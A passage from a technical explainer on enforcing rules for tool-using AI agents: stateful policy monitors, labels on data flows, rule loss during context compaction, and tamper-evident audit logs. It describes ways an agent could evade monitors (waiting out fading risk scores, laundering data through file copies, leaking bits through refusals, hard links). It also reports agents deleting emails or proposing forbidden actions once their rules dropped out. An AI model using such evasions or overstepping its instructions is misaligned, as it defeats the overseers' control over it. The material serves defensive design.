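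A common compromise is a risk score that carries over from one run to the next but fades. Wu and colleagues prove that fading by a fixed factor only makes the attacker wait. If an agent loses its privileges above a score of 0.3 and each quiet run multiplies the score by 0.8, an agent whose suspicious behaviour raised its score to 0.9 falls below the threshold after five quiet runs. The wait is the same whether the agent runs for a week or a year. Their system, LoopHarness, permanently stops the fading once a simple rule detects a breach of the loop's conditions, such as a failed integrity check on the agent's memory. A high score alone does not stop the fading, because a legitimate deletion can have serious consequences without being an attack.

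In the paper's tests, attacks that exploited state outside a single run succeeded in 88.4 to 97.6% of cases against the other defences and 0.1% against LoopHarness, which still completed 96.9% of clean tasks. The comparison favours LoopHarness, since the tests target state that the other defences discard. The paper's title is also broader than its result. In the induction for Rule 3, safe steps do guarantee a safe run of any length, because *total* carries over from one step to the next. That guarantee fails when each check uses a state that lacks something the policy depends on.

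### Why copying a file defeats a rule on file names

For Rule 4, counting is no help, because what matters is where the data has gone. Suppose the shop gives the agent a shell, a tool that runs typed commands, and the manager writes a rule that forbids uploading any file in the folder `ids`. The agent then runs three commands:

| Step | Command | Rule on file names | Label on *report.txt* afterwards | Rule on labels |
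|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload *report.txt* | allow | Public | allow |
| 2 | copy *ids/E.jpg* over *report.txt* | allow | Sensitive | allow |
| 3 | upload *report.txt* | allow | Sensitive | deny |

Steps 1 and 3 are the same command, so a rule that examines only the command must give both the same verdict. The flag *id_read* doesn't help if only the read_id tool sets it, because the copy command never shows the document to the model. A label attached to the data fixes this because it moves with each copy, regardless of the number of intermediate files.

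The three kinds of decision state suit different rules:

| Decision state | What the harness or engine stores | Shop rule it suits | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters and sets | Totals, unused approvals | Rules 2 and 3 | Stale values under parallel requests |
| Event history | Recorded calls with their times | Rules about order, such as "only after a check" | Events outside the session or the window |
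| Labels | A label for each file or value | Rule 4 | Data flows that nobody observes |

Sistla and colleagues classify FIDES (Costa and colleagues), CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues) and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo and colleagues) as systems that propagate labels through an agent's tool calls. All three require advance knowledge of what each tool does with its inputs. That is a reasonable assumption for refund, send and read_id, whose effects the shop can write down, but it fails for a shell command that runs an arbitrary script.

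FIDES and CaMeL also separate the part of the agent that decides what to do from the part that processes untrusted data. This separation could solve a problem with Rule 4, which stops the agent from answering customer E once it has read her document. If the part that writes to E never receives the document, its messages contain nothing derived from the document. The manager would have to reword the rule to forbid sending data derived from a document, and the harness would have to track whether each value was derived from one.

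### Tether's labels

Tether, the system by Sistla and colleagues, extends labels to agents that can use a shell. Its decision state has three parts: a label *T* on the agent's working memory, the agent's privilege level (user or administrator), and a map from each file or network address to its labels. Each file has labels for its content and for other attributes, such as its size and location.

An example policy uses labels with two components. Confidentiality runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and integrity is either Trusted or Untrusted. To combine two labels, written ⊔, Tether takes the stricter value of each component, so (Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) is (Sensitive, Untrusted). Four of the eleven rules for updating the state, restricted to file content, are:

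```
read(r):       T         :=  T ⊔ label(r)
write(r):      label(r)  :=  label(r) ⊔ T
copy(r, d):    label(d)  :=  label(r) ⊔ folder(d)
delete(r):     label(r)  :=  lowest label
```

Here folder(*d*) is the location label of the folder containing *d*. Reading a file raises the label on working memory, because the model may repeat what it has read. Writing raises the label on the file, because the agent may write down something it remembers. Copying leaves *T* unchanged, because the data passes from file to file without reaching the model. An agent can therefore move identity documents between folders and then still write to customers.

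None of the eleven rules lowers *T*, so once the agent has read a Sensitive document, its working memory stays Sensitive for the rest of the run. Sistla and colleagues left out an action for declaring data safe to release because their policy did not need one. The shop probably would need one, for instance to let a manager release a checked reply to E.

### What Tether proves

The policy language and its semantics are in Lean, and the program that makes the decisions runs the same definition. Four theorems hold for every policy in the language:

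- If a rule in a policy denies an action, adding more rules to that policy cannot make it allowed.
- If a policy requires a second policy and that one denies an action, the action is denied whatever the first policy contains.
- The order in which an author lists rules and required policies doesn't affect the verdict.
- A denied action leaves the security state unchanged.

These theorems are useful to authors who combine policies from several people, but, like Cedar's theorems about its authorizer, they don't show that any particular policy is safe. A policy that has no rules and allows everything satisfies all four theorems. The last theorem follows almost directly from the definition of the monitor, which keeps the old state after a denial.

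A rejected command can still reveal information. A script could read E's document without printing anything and attempt a forbidden upload only if her birth year is even. If the harness tells the agent that it refused the command, the agent learns one bit of the document, but *T* does not change. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether cannot precisely control such implicit flows, because that would require comparing several possible runs, and a monitor observes only one.

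The stronger results concern one policy of 24 rules, which the team wrote for its experiments. It proved seven invariants for every initial state and every finite sequence of allowed actions. Three of them are:

- **No secret access.** If the agent starts without Secret data, data labelled Secret never enters its working memory.
- **No exfiltration.** Secret data reaches only local hosts, and Sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services.
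- **No tainted escalation.** Once the agent has observed Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the monitor denies every attempt to gain higher privileges.

Part of the first invariant is easy to prove by hand. Only reading a resource and receiving data from the network can change *T*, and the policy denies both when the source is Secret. So if *T* is at most Sensitive before a step, it is at most Sensitive afterwards, and by induction this holds for runs of any length.

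This establishes a fact about labels, but the owner cares about the data. If the copy rule didn't pass on the label, *T* would stay at Sensitive while the agent read a copy of a Secret file. The paper's theorem therefore defines the flow of data separately from the labels, and also shows that initially Secret data never flows into working memory. The proof needs a stronger invariant, that every place Secret data has reached is also labeled Secret. Each of the eleven update rules has to preserve this invariant.

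A policy author checks a new policy by stating a bad condition, such as "*T* is above Sensitive". A language model then tries to write a Lean proof that no run reaches that condition, or to find a sequence of actions that does. Lean checks either result. The solver checks for Cedar and OpenShell cover only single requests, so they could not establish these invariants unless somebody supplied the induction.

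Under this policy, the shop should label identity documents Sensitive, because the agent could not read them at all if they were Secret. The second invariant would then keep the documents inside the company however often the agent copied them. However, the proof takes the initial labels as given. If a new folder is labeled Public by default, the agent can upload all of it without violating any invariant.

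### From system calls to actions

The theorems are about abstract actions such as copy, but an agent with a shell types commands. To find out what a command does, a component called Isolate runs it on a disposable layer over the file system, so the real files don't change. Isolate records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open files, write data or connect to the network. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request until the monitor has decided. If the policy allows every inferred action, Isolate makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards them.

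Isolate infers the operation from the files a process has read before it writes. It reports a write if the process has read no files, a copy if it has read one, and a concatenation if it has read several. Text printed to the screen goes back to the model, so Isolate counts it as a read of every file the process has read so far. If the process sends data over the network, Isolate reports an upload of each of those files.

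System calls do not show what a program does with data between reading and writing. A script that reads *ids/E.jpg* and then writes "done" to *log.txt* makes much the same calls as one that copies the document. Isolate treats both as copies, because missing a real copy could let the document leave the company, while wrongly assuming a copy only causes a refusal. Similarly, a search through every folder opens every file, so Tether treats them all as seen by the agent. This kind of over-estimate caused 17 of the 74 false alarms in the benchmark tests.

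Over-estimating labels makes the decision state conservative for a rule that becomes stricter as labels rise, such as the rule on uploads. But one of Tether's rules becomes more permissive as a file's label rises. It lets the agent write to a file whose confidentiality label is at least as high as that of working memory. Suppose the agent has read a Sensitive document and wants to write to *log.txt*, a Public file that Isolate has wrongly relabelled as Sensitive. The monitor allows the write, which it would have refused under the true label. Tether would still block a later upload of *log.txt*, but software outside Tether that publishes the folder could publish the file because it doesn't check the label. An author who wants a conservative policy should therefore check how each rule's verdict changes when a label goes up.

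A missed flow is more dangerous. Suppose a command appends a Public file to a Secret one. If Isolate reported this as a plain copy, the copy rule would relabel the Secret file as Public, and every theorem about the policy would apply to the wrong sequence of actions. Proving that Isolate makes no such errors would require a formal description of every way Linux programs can move data, including pipelines, links and transfers inside the kernel. Sistla and colleagues instead fuzz Isolate, testing it with large numbers of generated inputs.

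The fuzzer first generates a plan of file operations for which it knows the correct abstract actions. It then chooses a random mechanism for each operation, such as a copy command, a pipeline or an append, runs the script in Isolate, and compares the verdict and labels with those for the original plan. The team also had an AI agent attack the system in ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the team fixed the gaps it found. One gap involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. Ten tasks are too few to show that no such gaps remain, and the fuzzer can try only the mechanisms its developers thought of.

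Tether blocks some channels that Isolate cannot trace, including shared memory. But its trusted base is still large. It includes the Linux kernel, the tracing tool, the file-system layer, the proxy, Isolate itself, and Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime.

### How far Tether's criticism of Dogwood holds

Sistla and colleagues argue that Dogwood keeps only a time-limited log of events, has no labels on files, can follow data through only a fixed number of copies, and misses flows the harness does not log. They base this on how Dogwood works. They did not test it on their benchmarks, because they thought its sandbox supports too few programs and its language could not express useful policies for shell commands.

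AWS's documentation confirms the time limit. A rule also has to name the events it matches. A rule that checks whether `report.txt` came from the `ids` folder could match a copy from that folder to `report.txt`, or two copies through an intermediate file. Each further copy needs another condition, and AWS permits at most three temporal operators per policy, so an agent that made enough copies would get past any such rule.

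A rule can also work without tracking copies. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes AWS's new sandbox for agents, which sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one event history. There, a Dogwood rule can block all outgoing web requests after the agent reads a file from a customer-data folder, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. Copying a document involves reading it, so the rule should apply however many copies follow, until the window closes. It also blocks harmless uploads, which Tether's labels would permit. Rule 4 as the manager wrote it forbids those uploads anyway, so for the refund agent the coarser rule is nearly what she asked for.

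The criticism about unlogged flows is correct for some files. If a user configures the sandbox to give the agent direct access to a folder, reads and writes there reach neither the policy engine nor the history. If a shop granted access to the `ids` folder this way, its Rule 4 would never apply. The remedy, according to Help Net Security, is to leave the folder off the list of directly accessible folders so that the agent has to go through the checkpoints. Marc Brooker of AWS also concedes that the sandbox has more code to trust than simpler ones, including the interpreters, and that a bug in that code could let an action bypass the policy.

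Unlike Dogwood, Tether cannot currently express the $500 limit, because its state contains no counts or sums. Sistla and colleagues list these as future work. The shop would not need Isolate to infer anything from system calls, because the refund agent's three tools have known effects.

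## Whether the rules and facts reach the model

A complete decision state gives the policy engine the facts it needs, but the model receives only the prompt context, which can differ from that state. For example, the engine may have recorded $480 of refunds today while the latest figure in the prompt is $80. If the model then proposes a $40 refund, the engine refuses it and the shop loses a little time.

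Other rules are only in the prompt, not in the engine's policy. Suppose the manager tells the agent to hand the conversation to an employee if a customer mentions an injury. If that instruction drops out of the prompt, nothing else in the loop will apply it.

### How software assembles and shortens the prompt

The refund agent's prompt contains fixed text (general instructions and tool descriptions), the manager's rules, and the history of messages and tool results. A model accepts a limited number of tokens (word fragments), so the harness has to shorten a long history.

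The simplest method is truncation, which deletes the oldest messages. Most agent products instead use compaction. As *Slipstream* (2026) describes it, the agent pauses, a language model summarizes the history, and the agent continues from the summary. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), Claude Code, Codex and the frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex rely on such summaries.

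Suppose the manager types "Don't refund this order until the warehouse has the parcel" while the agent is working on order B. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, distinguishes three ways in which shortening can disable such a rule:

- Eviction: the harness deletes the message that contains the rule.
- Semantic weakening: the summary turns it into "refund order B when appropriate".
- Misbinding: the sentence survives, but "this order" now appears to mean order C.

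Shortening can also remove the source of a claim. If a customer says that the manager approved her $300 refund, a summary may record the approval as a fact. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of agents' long-term memories in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the limits on its authority. This mistake cannot release a payment, because the engine has its own record of approvals, but similar mistakes can mislead the model about other facts.

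Estimates of how many rules are lost in summaries vary widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted user instructions into long conversations and found that the shortened versions retained 17% of them on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of 269 user constraints. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap, since Wang and colleagues used mostly open-weight models and built many of their conversations by joining separate ones.

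Summaries also drop some kinds of instruction more often than others. In the real sessions, they dropped about 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone, but only 6% of the descriptions of what to build. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted 0.9 rules on average and the tenth omitted 1.9, although the software had instructed the model to keep constraints. Each summary starts from the previous one, so a dropped rule usually stays lost.

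### A property of the assembly code

The shop can't prove that a model will apply a rule, but it can prove that every prompt contains it:

```
for every model call, in every trace:
    for every rule r active at that moment:
        the prompt contains the exact text of r,
        with its number and the user and order it governs
```

The following code satisfies this safety property:

```
K    := exact text of every active rule, with its number, user and order
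room := limit − size(fixed text) − size(K)
if room < 0, stop
D    := shorten(history, room)
if size(D) > room, stop
call the model with the fixed text, then K, then D
```

The first line puts every active rule into K, no later line changes K, and the last line sends all of it. The proof doesn't depend on what *shorten* does, so we can treat *shorten* as a procedure with no body, as Moon and Varshney treat the model. K arrives intact even if *shorten* is a language model that a customer has manipulated. The proof also requires no claim about the model that receives the prompt, because the property concerns only that model's input.

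The proof assumes that the list of active rules is correct. The harness can't determine before the call which action the model will propose, so Santos-Grueiro includes every rule that could apply to any available action. Once the model proposes an action, the monitor narrows the list to the rules that apply to it.

The other assumptions are that no other code calls the model and that the provider passes the text on unchanged. Salle and colleagues note that Anthropic's API can summarize a conversation on the company's servers, so the shop would have to leave that feature off. A server may also retain internal state from steps that the harness has undone. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which this retained state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the deleted text.

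### Trimming a prompt to 8,000 tokens

Suppose the fixed text takes 3,000 tokens, the rules 1,200 and the history 5,000, and the limit is 8,000 after leaving room for the reply. The total is 9,200, so the harness has to remove 1,200 tokens. If the manager gave the rules in the first message of the conversation, the result depends on what the harness removes first:

| Trimming method | What the model receives | Are the rules present? |
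|---|---|---|
| Delete the oldest messages, rules included | 3,000 fixed, 5,000 history | No |
| Delete the newest messages | 3,000 fixed, 1,200 rules, 3,800 oldest history | Yes, but the customer's latest message is gone |
| Summarize rules and history together | 3,000 fixed, up to 5,000 summary | Depends on the summary |
| Set the rules aside, then delete the oldest history | 3,000 fixed, 1,200 rules, 3,800 newest history | Yes |

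The first method removes exactly the rules. The prompt then fits the limit, so the harness reports no error. The code above uses the last method if *shorten* deletes the oldest messages.

If the manager adds rules until they take up 5,100 tokens, the fixed text and rules together take up 8,100. Trimming the history cannot make them fit, so the code fails closed.

### What *Ghost in the Context* measured

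Santos-Grueiro calls the property policy-carriage integrity, which requires every applicable rule to be present, sound and correctly bound in the prompt. A sound wording permits nothing that the original forbids, so a paraphrase can qualify. A stricter wording, such as "all refunds need approval", is also sound, but he counts the extra refusals as a drawback. Requiring the rule's exact text is more demanding, but a program can check for it.

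The attacker in this threat model supplies content that the agent has to process, such as a support ticket. She controls the ticket's length, timing, repetition and phrasing, but not the software, the model or the access controls. A long enough ticket may push the agent's rules out of the prompt, so she doesn't need to tell the agent to ignore them. A long tool result can also push the rules out, even when there is no attacker.

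His audit measures pressure, which is the size of the history divided by the space left for it after the fixed text, the reply and the rules. In the shop's prompt, pressure is 5,000/3,800, or about 1.3. In 25 artificial cases, truncation and rolling summaries preserved the rules in all 5 cases with pressure below 1. Both methods lost the rules in 7 of 10 cases of moderate overflow and in all 10 severe cases. Inserting the exact active rules at every call preserved them in all 25 cases.

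The main experiment used recorded runs from two agent frameworks, with 1,672 model calls from 90 customer-service tasks in AutoGen and 324 from five programming tasks in OpenHands. These histories were short. The highest pressure was 0.044 in AutoGen and 0.113 in OpenHands, so Santos-Grueiro simulated higher pressures. He compared a rule in protected system text with the same rule stored as an early message, and measured how often it survived:

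| Method of shortening | Location of the rule | Pressure 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | System text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Early message | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keep beginning and end | Early message | 43% | 26% | 15% | 0% |
| AutoGen, message buffer | Early message | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| OpenHands, rolling | System text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
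| OpenHands, rolling | Early message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summary | Early message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Two settings that never shorten anything also kept the rule, but at high pressure they did so only by exceeding the budget. The simulation used recorded lengths, so the zeros for summaries presumably mean that the rule was in the summarized part, not that anyone read a summary and found it wrong. The experiment shows that a rule's location matters in these frameworks, but not how often real applications store rules as ordinary messages.

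A second experiment tested what happens when the rules themselves may not fit. Santos-Grueiro ran 48 cases with and without a preflight check, which confirms before each call that the complete set of rules fits:

| Method | Called the model with a rule missing | Refused to call | Refused although the active rules would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active rules, no check | 25 | 0 | |
| Active rules with check | 0 | 25 | 0 |
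| All rules, including inactive ones, with check | 0 | 48 | 23 |
| ControlCapsule, long format | 0 | 31 | 6 |
| ControlCapsule, short format | 0 | 27 | 2 |

ControlCapsule is his fuller design, which adds each rule's origin, identifiers and a record for auditors. These additions take up space and so cause extra refusals, and he claims no measured advantage for it over the plain check. The plain check refused 25 of 48 cases, and in all 25 the model would otherwise have worked from an incomplete set of rules. The cases were meant to strain the budget, so this is not an everyday refusal rate. After a refusal, the harness can split the task, use a larger budget or pass the case to a person.

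### Why summaries need a different treatment

To prove that a summary preserves a rule, we would have to compare the meanings of two English texts, and English has no formal semantics. The proof also assumes that the model writing the summary could write anything. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the shortened context alone. Keeping the original allows a later comparison, but a person or a model would still have to judge whether the two texts agree.

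Shah and Kathrotia separate the checks that ordinary code can do from those that need a model. Code can compare fingerprints of rule files and check that every order number in the history also appears in the summary, but it can't tell whether a reworded sentence still forbids the same thing. They tested both kinds of check on 120 runs with planted faults and 120 without. The exact checks caught 91.7% of the faults with no false alarms. As one would expect, they missed only rules that a paraphrase had dropped without losing any identifiers. Adding model-based checks raised the detection rate to 98.3%. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the checks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the checks would work on real agents.

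For the parts of the prompt that matter most, the shop can avoid summaries and prove two simpler properties: protected text stays verbatim, as K does in the code above, and every item carries a correct record of its source. If the harness combines source labels as Tether does, by keeping the least trusted one, text that depends on a customer's message never carries the manager's label. A customer can still write "New rule from the manager" in her ticket, but the harness will mark the sentence as hers and never add it to K. But one customer message makes an entire summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted messages separately.

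A rule that the manager types into a conversation also has to get into the protected list. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and copy any constraint it found into the list. The list contained 90 to 95% of the constraints, and compliance on multiple-choice questions about the agent's next response rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. But the copying model can miss a rule, and the proof covers only rules on the list. Having the manager enter each rule in a form would close this gap.

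### When the model ignores a rule it can see

Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

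Santos-Grueiro found the same problem in supplementary tests. Three small models proposed a forbidden action in 34.5% of 84 runs with the exact rules in every prompt, compared with 25.0% under truncation. Six commercial models did so in 13.7% of runs with the rules and 28.0% under truncation. In both sets of tests, a deterministic guard stopped every forbidden action before it ran.

A missing rule doesn't always lead to a bad action. In a more tightly controlled test with five models, none of 90 runs produced a forbidden proposal. The rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of them, so the result is compatible with a true rate of forbidden proposals of up to about 14% under those conditions. The tool descriptions also hinted at the rule in every run.

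Models can also read the same rule differently. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents the same 278-word rules file. One line told them to protect against duplicate requests, and another told them to do exactly what the task asked. In his tasks, these two instructions conflicted. Three agents did what the task asked. Codex protected against duplicates instead, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri also ran agents for 90 steps behind a gate with no model in it. They attempted something forbidden in five of those steps, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. The study is small, and for most of the boundaries the gate enforced, a scripting error prevents it from showing whether the rules file changed what agents attempted.

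### Which rules belong in the engine

The policy engine should enforce any rule whose violation would cause serious harm, provided it can check the rule from the proposed action and recorded facts. The prompt should also state the rule so that the model makes fewer proposals that the engine rejects, but the shop's safety won't depend on the prompt.

Many written rules don't meet this condition as they stand. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, extracted 870 security rules from 481 public instruction files for Claude Code. Only about 4 to 16% had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. "Never run npm publish" has one because the software can recognize the command, but "Never put customer secrets in logs" has none because somebody has to judge what counts as a secret. These figures understate what an engine could enforce, since Yan excluded controls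 that need extra code, such as the shop's daily limit.

Some rules divide into a part for the engine and a part for the model:

| Instruction | What the engine can enforce | What remains for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $100 need approval | All of it | Nothing |
| Refund damaged goods only after seeing a photo | A photo for that order is on file | Whether the photo shows damage |
| Never promise a refund before it goes out | Little, unless messages use fixed templates | The wording |
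| Hand over the conversation if the customer mentions an injury | Nothing directly | Noticing the injury and handing over |

The last rule is hard for the engine to enforce because it requires an action, and the engine can only refuse actions. The shop could make the engine refuse to close a conversation until the agent has recorded whether the customer mentioned an injury, but the model would still supply the answer. A proof that the instruction is in every prompt is therefore worth more for this rule than for the refund limits, which the engine enforces even if the prompt omits them.

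## Whether the journal can be altered unnoticed

A month later, the manager finds a $300 payment on the shop's bank statement that nobody remembers approving. The journal should show what the agent proposed and what the engine decided, but somebody with access to the file may have edited it. Journal integrity means that nobody can change, remove or reorder a recorded entry without detection.

Detection requires something to compare the journal with. Suppose an auditor keeps a commitment, a short value computed from the whole journal at some moment. Integrity then means:

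```
if    c is the commitment to journal J
and   a later journal J′ passes the auditor's check against c
then  J′ begins with exactly the entries of J, in the same order
```

No cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting the journal, as Schneier and Kelsey (1998) point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Preventing deletion requires a medium nobody can rewrite, such as a paper printout.

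Integrity is separate from secrecy, since an auditor can detect changes to a journal that everybody can read. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) leaves secrecy to encryption. Integrity is also separate from completeness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a journal design for agents that use tools, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the recorder protects only the events that reach it. Integrity does not make an entry true, either. If the harness pays $800 and writes "paid $80", a journal with perfect integrity preserves the false entry.

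### A hash chain over four refunds

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for SHA-256.

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry covers both that entry and the previous hash:

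| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund(A, $80): allowed, paid | h1 = H(start, entry 1) |
| 2 | refund(B, $300): denied | h2 = H(h1, entry 2) |
| 3 | refund(B, $300): allowed, paid | h3 = H(h2, entry 3) |
| 4 | refund(C, $100): allowed, paid | h4 = H(h3, entry 4) |

Suppose an employee changes the $300 in entry 3 to $30. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a value other than h3, so the check fails at entry 3. If the employee also replaces h3 with the new value, the check fails at entry 4, because h4 depends on the old h3. Removing entry 2 or swapping entries 1 and 2 also breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, keeps its decisions in such a chain and includes a sequence number in each hash. Its checker reports whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong predecessor or an altered row.

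The employee can also recompute h4. The formula is public, so a short program can rewrite a chain of any length and keep every link valid. But he cannot make the new chain end in the old h4 without finding a collision. An auditor who copied h4 beforehand will therefore notice the change, which can't be detected from the file alone.

The last hash, or head, is therefore the commitment in the definition above. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that modifying a row in an agent harness's ledger breaks the chain, but stresses that the guarantee is only as strong as the strongest witness holding the head. A copy of the head in the operator's terminal is weak evidence, a copy in an append-only build log is better, and a copy countersigned by a service that the agent's run cannot reach is best.

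### Signatures, and keys that the harness erases

A digital signature on each hash stops anybody without the key from rewriting the chain. But an attacker who breaks into the computer that holds the key can sign her own version.

Signatures without a chain protect even less. In *Verifiability-First Agents*, Gupta (2025) proposes a signed receipt for every tool call, with an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the arguments and the result, and the time. He asserts that the receipts form an immutable sequence, but gives no theorem. Each signature protects the contents of its own receipt, but no field refers to the previous receipt, and the identifiers only have to be unique. If somebody deleted the receipt for the $300 refund, the remaining signatures would still be valid.

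One way to limit the damage from a break-in is to replace the signing key regularly and erase the old one. This is called forward security. Bellare and Yee (2001) applied it to access logs in a paper whose first version dates to 1998, the year in which Schneier and Kelsey published their scheme. Without its encryption and access permissions, the latter works like this:

```
Y[j]   = H(Y[j−1], entry j)        the hash chain
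Z[j]   = MAC(A[j], Y[j])           a tag on the chain so far
A[j+1] = H(A[j]), then erase A[j]  the next key
```

MAC stands for message authentication code, a tag that only someone with the key can compute. A separate trusted machine holds the first key, so it can compute all the later ones and check every tag. The harness cannot compute earlier keys from later ones, because recovering A[3] from A[4] would require inverting the hash.

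Suppose the attacker breaks in after the harness has written entry 4 and replaced its key. She finds A[5], so she can write whatever she likes from entry 5 onwards. To change entry 3, she would need a new tag under A[3], which no longer exists on that machine. If she breaks in before the harness erases A[4], she can forge entry 4 as well. No copy of an old key can survive elsewhere either, because a backup of the harness's memory that contains A[3] would let her forge everything from entry 3 onwards.

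Anyone who can check these tags can also forge them, because checking and writing use the same keys. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates the two with public-key cryptography, so an outside accountant could check the shop's journal without being able to write to it.

Forward security depends on the harness being honest until the break-in. A shop that wants to hide refunds from a tax inspector can keep its old keys instead of erasing them. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that the party keeping the log may be dishonest from the first entry, and rely on auditors who repeatedly demand proof. With a hash chain, an auditor has to process every entry between the one in question and the head, so proving that one event is present in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data. Crosby and Wallach reduced this to about 3 KB by using a tree.

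### An eight-entry Merkle tree

A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until only one is left, the root. For eight entries, d1 to d8:

```
                      root
                 /            \
           h1234                h5678
          /     \              /     \
       h12       h34        h56       h78
       / \       / \        / \       / \
     h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
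```

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on such trees. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies its second version, puts a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes, so h1 = H(0, d1) and h12 = H(1, h1, h2). Without these prefixes, somebody could present h1 and h2 joined together as a single journal entry. Four such false entries would have the same root as the original eight.

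An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the journal with a given root. Suppose an accountant has the root and wants to confirm that entry 6 is a $45 refund. The harness sends her the entry and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. She then computes:

1. h6 from the entry;
2. h56 from h5 and h6;
3. h5678 from h56 and h78;
4. the root from h1234 and h5678.

If the result matches her root, the entry is in the journal at position 6. She doesn't need the other seven entries.

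The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and each extra level doubles the number of entries. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so 20 hashes are enough for a million. With SHA-256 they take up 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a later journal only adds entries to an earlier one. Suppose the accountant recorded the root, H(1, h1234, h56), when the journal had six entries. To link it to the eight-entry root, the harness sends h1234, h56 and h78. The first two must produce the old root, and all three must produce the new one. If they do, the first six entries are the same in both journals, and she can discard the old root. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

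These proofs can leak information. The accountant receives h5, the hash of an entry she wasn't meant to see. If that entry is only an order number and an amount, she can hash every plausible combination until one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry prevents this.

Crosby and Wallach's design also lets auditors search a log without reading all of it. For the shop, each node could store the largest refund amount below it, and the hashes would cover these amounts too. If the accountant asks for refunds above $100 and h5678 stores $95, the harness can omit that whole branch. She still has to spot-check some of the omitted entries, because a dishonest harness might have labelled a $300 refund as $95. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than a refund agent would need.

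### Two histories with the same root

It would be false to claim that different journals always have different roots, since collisions exist. The theorem instead gives a procedure that extracts a collision from any two accepted proofs that disagree:

```
if    verify(root, n, i, x, P) = accept
and   verify(root, n, i, y, Q) = accept
and   x ≠ y
then  find(n, i, x, P, y, Q) returns u ≠ v with H(u) = H(v)
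```

Here *n* is the number of entries, *i* a position, *x* and *y* two claimed entries for that position, and *P* and *Q* their inclusion proofs.

To prove it, we compare the two checks from the root down. Both end with the same root. If they hashed different inputs to get it, those inputs are a collision. If the inputs were the same, both checks also have the same hash one level down, and we repeat the comparison there. The path ends at *x* and *y*, which differ, so the inputs must differ at some level. The eight-entry tree has at most four pairs of inputs to compare.

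Two different complete journals with the same root also yield a collision, by the same argument applied to every branch. Crosby and Wallach call the corresponding result for consistency proofs historical consistency. If two roots pass the consistency check, nobody can prove one entry at, say, position 3 against the old root and a different one against the new root without finding a collision.

The theorem compares entries as bytes. If the software that encodes them leaves out the currency, refunds of $80 and €80 have the same hash and an auditor cannot distinguish them. A proof about the journal should therefore also show that the encoding always produces different bytes for different records.

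Researchers have machine-checked several versions of this argument. *Error Credits* (2024) verifies a program that checks inclusion proofs. It treats the hash function as random and shows that the probability of a collision causing a wrong answer is at most proportional to the height of the tree. *Logical Relations for Formally Verified Authenticated Data Structures* (2025) compares the verifier with an ideal program that uses the plain tree without hashes. It proves security, meaning that an accepted answer matches the ideal program's answer unless there is a collision, and correctness, meaning that the verifier accepts honest proofs.

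Other proofs cover production code. *Verification of a Merkle Patricia Tree Library Using F* (2021) describes a library written for the Tezos blockchain and cites a verified Merkle tree in the cryptographic library EverCrypt. A team could use such a component without writing its own proofs about Merkle trees.

All of this assumes that SHA-256 collisions are hard to find and that the auditor has the correct root. An attacker who can influence which root the auditor has doesn't need to find a collision to alter the journal unnoticed.

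### Cutting off the newest entries

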